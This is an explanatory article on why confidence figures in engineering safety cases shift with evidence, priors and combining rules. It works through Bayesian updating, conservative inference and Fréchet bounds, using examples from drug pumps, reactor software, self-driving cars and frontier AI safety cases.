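# Why confidence figures in safety cases can shift greatly with small changes in evidence or argument structure

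## What a safety case is and what a confidence figure in it means

A safety case is an organised argument, based on evidence, for treating a system as safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railway signalling, cars and offshore oil platforms. In Canada, the national regulator must accept a safety case before anyone can get a licence to operate a nuclear facility, as Diemert notes in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026). The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security and other properties.

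A safety case cannot prove its conclusion, because testing never covers everything a system might meet and the people who write and review the argument make mistakes. Readers therefore have to decide how far to believe the conclusion. Researchers have proposed a dozen or more methods for expressing this degree of belief as a number, such as 96%. A single test result can change the number a good deal, and merely splitting a claim in two can also change it. Readers need to know what the number measures to tell which of these changes deserve attention.

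### Where the practice came from

The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its plant designs in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and a law of 1965 made them compulsory. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the spread to other industries back to a government committee under Lord Robens. Its report of 1972 held that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Disasters did the rest. An accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, a release of dioxin followed at Seveso in Italy, and in 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167. The Piper Alpha inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and within a decade its reportable accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. (That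 is a before-and-after comparison, which cannot by itself credit the safety cases with the fall.)

Early safety cases were long narratives. In the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers, engineers found they had no good way to fit software into such a narrative. They began to require an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. Even then, the argument was hard to find. In 1995, three reviewers complained that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract it. Diagrams came into use during the 1990s, with a box for each claim and item of evidence and lines connecting them. Such a diagram also makes it natural to calculate, because an assessor can attach a number to every box.

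### The parts of the argument

The US Food and Drug Administration requires a safety case for infusion pumps, the machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein. A much simplified and invented case for such a pump might contain four claims:

- Top-level claim: the pump is safe for use on a hospital ward.
- Subclaim: the pump never delivers more than the prescribed dose.
- Subclaim: the pump stops before air in the line can reach the patient.
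- Sideclaim: overdose and air in the line are the only ways in which the pump could seriously harm a patient.

The top-level claim is the parent of the other three, and the evidence is at the bottom. Test records support the claims about the dose control and the air sensor. The report of a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the pump could do harm, supports the sideclaim.

The sideclaim works logically like the two subclaims. If it is false, the top-level claim no longer follows, however good the tests were. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, keep it separate because, in practice, such conditions often account for most of the remaining doubt, and a separate box makes people look at them.

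A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. For example, a ward might report a double dose. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example if the tests ran on last year's software. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence or subclaims to the parent claim. The invented pump case has an obvious undercutting defeater, because its list of hazards omits a pump that stops without an alarm, which can harm a patient by withholding the drug.

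### A probability in a claim and confidence in the claim

Confidence is an assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that these probabilities are judgements, preferably reached by consensus, rather than measured frequencies.

A claim can itself contain a probability, which is different from an assessor's confidence in the claim. Suppose the pump's second subclaim becomes "when air enters the line, the pump fails to stop in fewer than one in 1,000 cases". The one in 1,000 describes the pump. An assessor who has read the test records may then be 96% confident that the claim is true, and that figure describes the assessor's state of knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, illustrate the difference with a coin. The number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is uncertain because each toss is random.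 If a stranger hands over the coin, we are also unsure whether it is fair.

So 96% confidence in a claim leaves a 4% chance that the claim is false, which does not mean that the system fails 4% of the time. The difference is clearest when the claim contains no number, such as "the software is correct". Correct software never fails because of its own faults, but incorrect software may fail daily or once in a century, and the 4% does not show how often. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that 95% confidence in an aircraft system being free of critical faults leaves a 5% chance that it contains some, and that even then most flights might never trigger them.

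The pump's overall chance of failure is its chance of failure if the claim is true, weighted by confidence in the claim, plus its chance of failure if the claim is false, weighted by doubt. Suppose the pump fails once in 1,000 times if the claim is only just true, and once in 100 if it is false. With 96% confidence, the overall chance is 0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.00136, or about one failure in 735. It would be around 4% only if the pump failed every time when the claim was false.

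A confidence figure means little without the exact wording of its claim. The same evidence may justify 90% confidence in a demanding claim about reliability and 99% in a weaker one, so a developer can raise the figure by weakening the claim.

The question has become pressing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024. They also object that much of this work builds the argument once the model exists, to support a release decision, whereas older industries start it with the design and maintain it until the system is retired.

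*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case whose top-level claim is that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim rests on two subclaims: that the model would give no real help to attackers who use conventional methods, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Nobody can be certain of either. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, so developers must decide for themselves when they have done enough. A confidence figure is an attractive way to decide, provided it is reliable enough.

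A confidence figure can be compared to a weather forecaster's record. A forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times in 20 deserves 95% confidence. The comparison helps separate a forecast from its reliability, but it makes the figures in safety cases seem better supported than they are. A forecaster's predictions are checked every day, while the assessor of a new reactor or a new model has no long run of similar cases to count.

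### From the evidence upward

In most methods, assessors first judge how strongly each item of evidence supports the claim directly above it in the diagram. A formula called the combining rule then converts confidence in the lower claims into confidence in the claim above them, and this step repeats up to the top-level claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a small example with a single subclaim. The parent claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might activate. The subclaim is that testing exercised the program to a specified extent, and the assessor has 80% confidence in it. The assessor has 90% confidence in the sideclaim that the measurements were taken on the code that runs, and assigns a factor of 0.95 to the inference from "tested to this extent" to "no unreachable code". Confidence in the parent claim is the product, 0.8 ×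 0.9 × 0.95 = 68.4%.

When several subclaims support one parent claim, there are different rules for combining the confidence figures. In another of their examples, the claim "software correct" rests on passed tests (97%), a correct specification (99%) and a correct method of judging the test results (92%). A plain average of the three gives 96%, while other rules give different figures from the same inputs.

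### Sensitivity and the choice of scale

Sensitivity is how much the calculated confidence changes when an input or the argument's structure changes. In the unreachable code example, each percentage point of confidence in the sideclaim changes the result by 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 points, and each point of confidence in the subclaim changes it by 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 points.

Percentage points can mislead, though, especially at the high confidence levels safety cases are meant to reach. A rise in confidence from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 points but cuts doubt from 1% to 0.1%, a factor of ten. A rise from 50% to 59% adds ten times as many points but removes less than a fifth of the doubt. If harm follows when the claim is false, doubt is what matters, and the first rise reduces it by a far larger proportion.

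Odds make such changes visible. The odds of a claim are confidence divided by doubt:

| Confidence | Doubt | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 to 1 |

Odds also treat the two ends of the scale alike. When confidence rises from 1% to 10%, doubt falls only from 99% to 90%, but the claim has gone from almost certainly false to merely unlikely, and its odds have risen elevenfold. To interpret a statement that a method is "sensitive" or "stable", readers therefore need to know whether it refers to changes in percentage points, doubt or odds.

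### Three reasons why a figure changes

The most obvious reason for a confidence figure to change is new information about the system, such as the pump passing a further round of tests or a ward reporting an overdose. Diemert expects confidence to rise during development as evidence comes in, and to fall in service if the assumptions behind the case stop holding. Confidence should also differ between a thorough test programme and a thin one. A measure that didn't respond to any of this would be useless. Even a large change may be right, because one confirmed overdose refutes the claim that the pump "never delivers more than the prescribed dose".

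A figure can also change because someone revises their judgement of the same information. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a claim that a test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is correct, is sound. The evidence is that it performed well on the previous version of the system, which at first looks fairly strong. Then a critic asks whether the requirements have changed since. They have, a little, and without further detail the evidence turns out to be worth nothing for the new version. The validation report is the same as before. Confidence ought to drop, but the size of the drop reflects how badly the assessor had misread the evidence and not any change in the system. (The boundary with new information is not sharp, since the assessor may have had to look up the requirements.)

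The last reason a confidence figure can change is that someone restructures the argument, even if the system and the evidence stay the same. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Graydon and Holloway, two critics of these methods. A parent claim rests on two subclaims, with 95% and 50% confidence, and its own confidence is their average, 72.5%. If someone replaces the stronger subclaim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average of all eleven is 90.9%, without any new evidence.

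Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would justify less than 95% confidence. That is a fair reply if the assessor lowers the ten figures, but the averaging rule doesn't require this. Their weighted version of the rule is a more reliable fix. If the ten pieces together keep the original subclaim's half share of the weight, the result is 72.5% again.

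Goodenough and colleagues found the same effect in their own measure. They consider a program with four blocks of code and two paths through it, and look for errors so gross that running the faulty line once would expose them. One successful test runs three of the blocks. If the argument goes block by block, the test eliminates three of four reasons for doubt, which they write as a confidence of 3/4, while if it goes path by path, the test eliminates one of two, which they write as 1/2. One reason for doubt remains either way. Their figure counts eliminated doubts and they do not treat it as a probability, so the two results do not contradict each other. However, they warn against using such figures to compare arguments.

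A measure that is meant to be a probability should not depend on how the argument is drawn. Whether the pump is safe depends on the pump and the ward, and an assessor's grounds for believing it is safe come from the evidence. Redrawing the diagram changes neither, so if the same claim on the same evidence receives 72.5% in one layout and 90.9% in another, at least one of the figures is wrong. If layout affects the figure, a developer could also raise it just by redrawing the diagram.

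Redrawing the diagram can still help an assessor notice a reason to change the confidence figure. An assessor who writes out the pump's sideclaim for the first time may realize that a patient could get too little of the drug. Confidence should then fall because of the underdosing risk, and it should fall by the same amount if the assessor thinks of that risk while using the old diagram.

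## How much one piece of evidence can move confidence

With one claim and one piece of evidence, the structure of the argument has no effect, and probability theory determines how far confidence should move. The change depends on how confident the assessor was beforehand and how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one, both of which are usually judgements.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

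Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the assessor's confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds express it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

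Suppose a drug pump would pass a certain test 95% of the time if its dose control were sound and 19% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 95/19 = 5, so a pass multiplies the odds that the dose control is sound by five. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence, or odds of 1:1, ends at 5:1, which is 83%. If the assessor starts at 90%, the odds rise from 9:1 to 45:1, or 97.8%. If the assessor starts at 99%, confidence rises to 99.8%. The same result therefore adds 33 percentage points, 8 points or less than one point, depending on the starting confidence. At 99%, only one point of doubt is left, and the pass removes about four fifths of it.

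Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) gives the example of a test for a condition present in one case in 200. A positive result is about 50 times as likely with the condition as without it, but it raises the odds of the condition only from 1:199 to about 1:4, a probability of 20%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, so a given item of evidence adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the assessor's initial confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a measure they credit to Good, to judge how well evidence discriminates before asking how much confidence it justifies.

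### A test that incorrect software can pass

Bloomfield and Rushby also build a Bayesian network for the claim "software correct", which a plain average put at 96%. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities and their dependencies, from which a program calculates probabilities. The evidence is that the software passed its tests. Programmers write the software from a specification, and testers use the same document to derive the test oracle, the means of judging each result. A mistake in the specification can therefore put the same error into both, and the wrong behaviour then passes the test.

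The inputs are illustrative:

- The specification is correct with a probability of 99%.
- The software is correct with a probability of 99% if the specification is correct and 50% if it is not.
- The specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it would probably show whether it is right, with a probability of 95% if it is correct and 20% if it is not.
- The oracle is correct with a probability of 99% if the specification is correct and testable, 70% if it is correct but hard to test, and at most 2% if it is incorrect.
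- Correct software always passes under a correct oracle and passes half the time under a bad one. Incorrect software passes 5% of the time under a correct oracle and much more often under a bad one.

Before any testing, confidence in the software is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50, or 98.5%. In the published results, correct software passes 98.53% of the time and incorrect software 33.07%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2.98. A pass therefore raises the odds that the software is correct from 66:1 to 197:1, or 99.49% confidence. Correct software fails 1.47% of the time and incorrect software 66.93%, so a failure divides the odds by about 46 and lowers confidence to 59.21%.

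A failure therefore counts for much more than a pass, and it would take three or four independent passes to offset one failure. Software that has failed is still more likely to be correct than not, because its odds were very high to begin with and a bad oracle sometimes rejects correct software. In practice, engineers would investigate the failure rather than accept 59% confidence.

Bad oracles also explain most of the false passes. About a third of the incorrect programs in this model come from an incorrect specification, in which case the oracle is almost certainly bad too. The oracle is bad for about 35% of incorrect programs but only 3% of correct ones.

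Bloomfield and Rushby then require a testable specification before testing begins. Incorrect software then passes only 13.33% of the time. Confidence after a pass rises by about a third of a percentage point to 99.85%, cutting doubt from 0.51% to 0.15%. Most of the improvement comes from the likelihood ratio, which rises from 2.98 to about 7.5. The rest comes from the prior, which rises to 98.9% because testable specifications are more often correct. After a failure, confidence drops to 36.33% instead of 59.21%. A more discriminating test moves confidence further in both directions, so here it is an improvement for confidence to be more sensitive to the result.

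The table gives incorrect software a 30% chance of passing under a bad oracle, but the published results are consistent with about 86%. A data entry error could explain the mismatch, since 30 and 5 rescaled to add up to 100% give 86% and 14%. With 30%, incorrect software passes 13.7% of the time, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is 7.2 instead of 2.98. Confidence becomes 99.79% after a pass and 53.0% after a failure. Changing this one entry from 86% to 30% more than halves the doubt that remains after a pass, almost as large an effect as requiring a testable specification.

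Neither value rests on data. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their probabilities were "plucked from the air", and they consider the network useful for the relationships it reveals. That use is reasonable because the oracle's weakness shows with either value, but the second decimal place of the confidence figure is meaningless.

### The effect of the starting point

The prior of 98.5% does much of the work in this example. The table keeps the published likelihood ratios of a pass and a failure and changes only the confidence before testing. (In the full network, changing the prior would usually change the likelihood ratios too, because the software and the oracle share a specification.)

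| Confidence before testing | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.9% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 16.5% |
| 98.5% | 99.5% | 59.2% |
| 99.9% | 99.97% | 95.6% |

An assessor who starts at 90% confidence instead of 98.5% ends at 96.4% after a pass. That leaves 3.6% doubt instead of 0.5%, about seven times as much, from the same test results. Further passes would bring the two assessors closer together in percentage points, but their odds will always differ by the same factor of about seven as long as they agree on the likelihood ratios.

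The bottom row shows that a failed test can have little effect on a very confident prior. Someone who was 99.9% sure beforehand is still 95.6% sure after the software fails the test. The arithmetic is right, and the conclusion may be too if the 99.9% reflects a long record with similar software and similar checks. If it reflects the development team's optimism, the failed test has had far too little influence.

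### Thousands of demands and one failure

Statistical testing uses a long run of trials instead of a single verdict on the tests. Each trial is a demand, an occasion when the system has to act, and the claim is usually that the probability of failure on demand is below some limit. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear reactor whose software-based protection system had to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000. The utility company volunteered to demonstrate this on a simulator, and the plan was to run 5,000 demands without a failure.

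For such a claim, the assessor needs a prior distribution, which spreads confidence over all possible values of the failure probability. Littlewood and Wright use the uniform distribution, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is a common way to represent ignorance, but it is rather pessimistic. Before testing, it gives 0.1% confidence that the system meets the limit and 50% confidence that it fails on more than half of its demands.

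After n demands without a failure, the probability that the claim is false is 0.999 raised to the power n + 1. It falls to 1% at 4,602 demands. No single success adds much confidence, but together they raise the odds that the claim is true from 1:999 to 99:1.

If one of the 4,602 demands fails, the same model gives 94.4% confidence, so doubt rises from 1% to 5.6%. The expected probability of failure doubles, from 1 in 4,604 to 1 in 2,302. A system at the limit would have about a 1% chance of completing the run without a failure but a 4.6% chance of failing once, so a run with one failure is much more consistent with an inadequate system. Returning to 99% confidence takes another 2,033 demands without a failure, for a total of 6,635. With two failures, the total rises to 8,402.

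This sensitivity is justified. Failures should be very rare if the claim is true, so one failure has to outweigh a great many successes.

The regulator in this case proposed that once engineers had fixed the fault behind a failure, the repaired software should be treated as new and pass the original test again. This ignored the failure, although it looked cautious because it gave no credit for earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright show that after a failure on the 1,000th demand, the software should have to handle another 5,635 demands without failing, compared with 4,602 in the original test. Repeating the same test also means that any system will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes its faults.

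Their own rule doesn't count the repair as an improvement. The little data available suggested that some faults contribute orders of magnitude more to unreliability than others, so removing one may barely improve reliability. A repair can also introduce a worse fault, which they admit their model doesn't allow for.

The wording of the requirement affects how much more testing is needed after a failure. "99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000" doesn't limit how bad the system might be in the remaining 1% of cases. Littlewood and Wright prefer to require a high probability that a specified number of further demands will all succeed. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure meet the first requirement and also give about 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will succeed. After one failure, however, the second requirement takes 9,229 demands in total, 2,594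 more than the 6,635 needed for the first.

All these figures assume that the simulated demands are typical of real ones and independent of each other, and that testers recognise every failure. The last assumption requires a perfect oracle, but the oracle was the weak point of the software-testing network.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors believe in a uniform prior, and few can describe their actual beliefs about every possible failure probability. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a statement they are prepared to defend, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005". Many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the worst conclusion after the test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) defines the worst conclusion as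 the lowest posterior confidence in a given limit on the failure probability that any of the permitted priors can produce.

In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor. A review of the plant's safety case found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that some of the reasoning was roughly that being reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as true. They set out to determine when such a step is legitimate.

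Before any testing, a small chance of failure on the next demand is much harder to justify than it sounds. If an assessor is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is below 0.0005, the worst prior consistent with that confidence puts 99% of the probability at exactly 0.0005 and the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.0105, about 21 times 0.0005, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

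One successful demand rules out a system that always fails, and lowers the worst case to 0.0030. After 50 successful demands with no failures, the worst case is 0.000573. Most of that improvement reflects how extreme the starting assumption was. With further successes the figure approaches 0.0005 but never goes below it, because the assessor has not said how likely smaller values are and the method gives no credit for them. If the assessor adds a 50% belief that the system has no faults, as part of the original 99%, the worst case after 1,000 successful demands is 0.00019 instead of 0.00050. The test record is the same, so the entire improvement depends on whether the assessor can justify that belief.

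In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the method to self-driving cars. They ask how many miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, who had about one fatality per 92 million miles in the American data used. A RAND Corporation study calculated 275 million miles using classical statistics, with no prior. Zhao and colleagues instead assume that the developer aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and has some confidence, before road testing, of having achieved it.

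In the worst case that fits this belief, the car is either exactly 100 times safer or very slightly worse than a human driver. If prior confidence in the goal is 90%, the odds have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1, roughly a doubling, which takes 69 million miles. For the same car with a prior confidence of 10%, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The figure of 69 million miles is conservative only if the assessor can justify the 90%. The method prevents assessors from accidentally adding assumptions, as they easily can when they choose a mathematically convenient prior, but it doesn't test whether their stated belief is reasonable. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on simple, separately verified safety systems and on the record of similar designs, which a reviewer can check.

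A fatality widens the gap between the miles required under different priors. After one death, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion miles to claim at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles with 95% confidence. An assessor using the conservative method needs 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence in the goal.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the amount of testing needed can depend heavily on the detailed shape of the prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 successful demands are enough to meet Littlewood and Wright's requirement for the next 46 demands. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities which that prior gives to a failure probability below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. With the worst prior that matches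 these three probabilities, meeting the requirement takes 46,861 demands. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the worst one.

The larger totals are not the true requirements, because they come from worst-case priors that concentrate all their probability on a few values. Salako and Muhammad stress that these priors don't represent what the assessor actually believes. The gap still shows that about nine tenths of the required testing can depend on details of the prior that nobody may have defended. Stating the prior more coarsely can have an even larger effect. If the highest range starts above roughly 1 in 4,600 instead of 1 in 10,000, then after a single failure no number of successes will satisfy the requirement.

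The worst-case prior for one claim may be too optimistic for another. An assessor who finds the worst prior for "the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000" has to search again for "the next 1,000 demands will succeed". Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the first prior makes the second result look better than it should.

### Telling a justified movement from a weak input

The amount of evidence needed to support a claim can depend heavily on a prior belief. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and then receives a major software update. If the developer is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles to support the same claim. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed from scratch. Beyond a certain point, more fatality-free miles with the old version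 even increase the number of miles the new one needs.

Surprisingly, a longer clean record for the old version can make the case for the new one harder. The worst-case prior places the developer's remaining doubt on the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the limit. A very long clean record makes an almost perfect old version more probable, which also makes this possibility more probable. The calculation is correct for someone who can say nothing more about how the two versions are related. The developer needs evidence about the update itself, such as an analysis of what changed, which more miles in the old version cannot provide.

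A practical check is to hold the evidence fixed and vary each input over the range the assessor cannot rule out. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds this into its method, using a set of priors to assess how reliably a language model completes tasks and reporting a range of results instead of a single figure. The range covers only the uncertainty included in the analysis. The method treats tasks as independent, each in a fresh session, so it doesn't apply to agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

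The fall from 99% to 94.4% after a failed demand passes this check reasonably well. A confirmed failure is new information about the system, so confidence should drop, though the exact size of the drop depends on the prior. The rise to 99.49% after the software passes its tests fails the check, because the result can change substantially without any new test. Starting at 90% gives 96.4% instead, and correcting one entry in the table more than halves the remaining doubt. When a decision depends on differences of that size, the assessor needs better grounds for the prior or a more discriminating test before relying on the extra decimal places.

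## How the rule for combining subclaims changes the result

When a parent claim rests on several subclaims, its confidence figure also depends on the combining rule. Take three subclaims with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. Bloomfield and Rushby list seven ways to combine them:

| Rule | Calculation | Confidence | Doubt | When it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | 0.45 | All three must be true, and no two are ever false together (otherwise a lower limit) |
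| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | 0.388 | All three must be true, and they are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | 0.239 | All three must be true, and each later figure takes the earlier subclaims as true |
| Equal average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Each subclaim covers a separate part of the problem, and the parts count equally |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 | 0.135 | The same, but the parts count unequally |
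| Maximum | the largest of the three | 0.90 | 0.10 | One is enough, and the strongest already covers whatever the others cover |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | 0.003 | One is enough, and their doubts are independent |

(The published formula for the weighted average swaps the last two subclaims, which would give 0.86. The order shown here gives the published 0.865.)

Doubt ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150.

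### When every subclaim must be true

Suppose the parent claim is that a system controls every hazard, and each of three subclaims concerns one hazard. Imagine 1,000 scenarios for how the system might turn out, all equally likely given what the assessor knows. The first subclaim is false in 100 of them, the second in 150 and the third in 200. The parent claim is false wherever at least one subclaim is false, so confidence in the parent claim depends on how much these groups overlap.

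If they don't overlap at all, the parent claim is false in 450 scenarios and confidence is 0.55. This is the sum of doubts. No other arrangement is worse, so the rule gives a safe lower limit even if the assessor knows nothing about how the subclaims are related. If the groups overlap as much as possible, the 100 and the 150 all fall within the 200, and 800 scenarios remain. Confidence that all three subclaims are true must therefore lie between 0.55 and 0.80. In general, for n subclaims with confidence c₁ to cₙ:

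max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ confidence that all are true ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ)

These limits are Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. They are the tightest limits that follow from the separate probabilities alone.

The product rule adds the assumption that the subclaims are independent, meaning the second is true equally often whether or not the first is, and likewise for the third. All three are then true in 900 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 612 scenarios.

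The conditional chain replaces this assumption with two further judgements. The first subclaim is true in 900 scenarios. The assessor judges that the second is true in 89% of those, which leaves 801, and that the third is true in 95% of the 801, which leaves 761. These percentages are higher than the original 85% and 80%, so this assessor thinks the subclaims tend to be true together. The chain is exact for any kind of dependence, but here the two extra judgements put the result 15 percentage points above the product.

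Sometimes the wording of the subclaims makes the figures conditional. Barrett and colleagues considered a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. It depends on detecting a new kind of cyber attack within one day (48% confidence), revising the safety case within five days of detection (81%) and taking the system offline within one day of the safety case failing (56%). Barrett and colleagues had only two rules from Bloomfield and Rushby to choose from. The sum of doubts gives zero, because the doubts add up to more than 100%, while the product gives 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby later pointed out that each step starts from the success of the one before, so the figures are conditional and their product of 21.8% is exact for these inputs. If the three figures had been unconditional, confidence in the claim could have been anything from 0 to 48%.

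### When one subclaim is enough

Subclaims can also be separate lines of argument for the same conclusion. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby's claim about unreachable code can rest on both testing and static analysis, which examines the code without running it. In this case, a figure of 0.90 is the confidence that one line of argument alone gives in the parent claim.

In the 1,000 scenarios, the three lines of argument leave 100, 150 and 200 open, and the parent claim remains in doubt only where all three leave the same scenario open. If the 100 lie within both larger groups, the weaker lines add nothing and confidence stays at 0.90, the maximum. If the doubts are independent, only 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 3 scenarios remain, and confidence is 0.997. If no scenario is open in all three, confidence reaches 1. The Fréchet bounds for this case are:

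max(c₁, …, cₙ) ≤ confidence that at least one is enough ≤ min(1, c₁ + … + cₙ)

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that assuming independence can cause larger errors when confidence figures are low. With two lines at 49% each, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. That range is wide in percentage points, but doubt can be understated by a larger factor when confidence is high. With both lines at 49%, the real doubt can be at most about twice the calculated 26%. With lines at 95% and 90%, the rule gives 0.5% doubt, but the real figure could be 5%, ten times as much.

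The product of doubts can also count the assessor's initial confidence twice. Suppose testing alone would bring the assessor to 95% confidence, or odds of 19:1, and static analysis alone to 90%, or 9:1. Multiplying the doubts gives 99.5% confidence, wherever the assessor started. If the two results are independent once we know whether the claim is true, Bayes' theorem gives combined odds of 19 × 9 divided by the prior odds. If the assessor started at 50%, that is 171:1, or 99.4%. If the assessor started at 90%, it is 19:1, or 95%, because static analysis alone would not have changed the assessor's confidence.

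### Why the results differ so much

The seven results do not all estimate the same quantity. Confidence that all three subclaims are true can range only from 0.55 to 0.80, so doubt varies by at most a factor of 2.25. If we assume independence and change only whether the parent claim needs all three subclaims or just one, doubt falls from 0.388 to 0.003, a factor of 129. Most of the spread therefore comes from the role the subclaims play in the argument. A reviewer can check that role by asking whether the parent claim could still be true if a given subclaim were false.

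The two averages, 0.85 and 0.865, fall in the gap between the two ranges. An average always lies between the smallest and largest figures. Confidence that all the subclaims are true can't exceed the smallest, and confidence that at least one is true can't be less than the largest. Unless the figures are equal, an average of confidence in whole subclaims is therefore neither of these confidences. For the claim that the system controls every hazard, 0.85 is impossible because the assessor is only 80% confident that it controls the third hazard.

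The error can be much larger. Graydon and Holloway, the critics who devised the example of ten smaller subclaims, also describe a parent claim with 20 subclaims, 19 with high confidence and one with very low confidence. If we set these at 95% and 5%, the average is 90.5%, but confidence that all 20 are true is at most 5%.

### When an average is coherent

Suppose a hospital will send a drug pump to one of three wards but has not decided which. The chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the assessor is 90%, 85% and 80% confident that the pump would be safe on each. Confidence that the pump will be safe on the ward it goes to is exactly the weighted average, 86.5%. The pump goes to the first ward in 500 of the 1,000 scenarios and is safe in 450 of those. The other two wards add 255 and 160 safe scenarios, for a total of 865.

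Each figure now represents confidence within one part of the problem, and the 0.90 contributes only 0.45 to the total. The contributions can be added because exactly one part applies in each scenario. This total is different from the confidence that the pump would be safe on all three wards, which can't exceed 80%.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the weighted average to hazards. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, including both at once. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three subclaims, they get 90.5% for the parent claim. If the weights are the chances that each kind of event comes next, this is a sensible figure for "the system will handle the next hazardous event". The probability that "the system handles all hazardous events" is lower, at most 80%. A safety case usually needs this stronger claim, because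 the system has to handle every hazard it meets during its life. An assessor who uses the average should check that the parent claim concerns one part at a time.

### Separating logic from probability

Bloomfield and Rushby treat subclaims differently when they check the logic and when they calculate confidence. In the logical check, the parent claim stands only if every subclaim is true, even when the subclaims are separate lines of argument. For example, testing and static analysis must both be sound, and a reader who rejects one can't rely on the other alone. When calculating confidence, they ask how much of the doubt about the parent claim each subclaim removes. Subclaims can deal with different circumstances or with the same circumstances in different ways, and a logical "and" doesn't distinguish between these cases. They conclude that no single combination of logic and probability works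 well everywhere.

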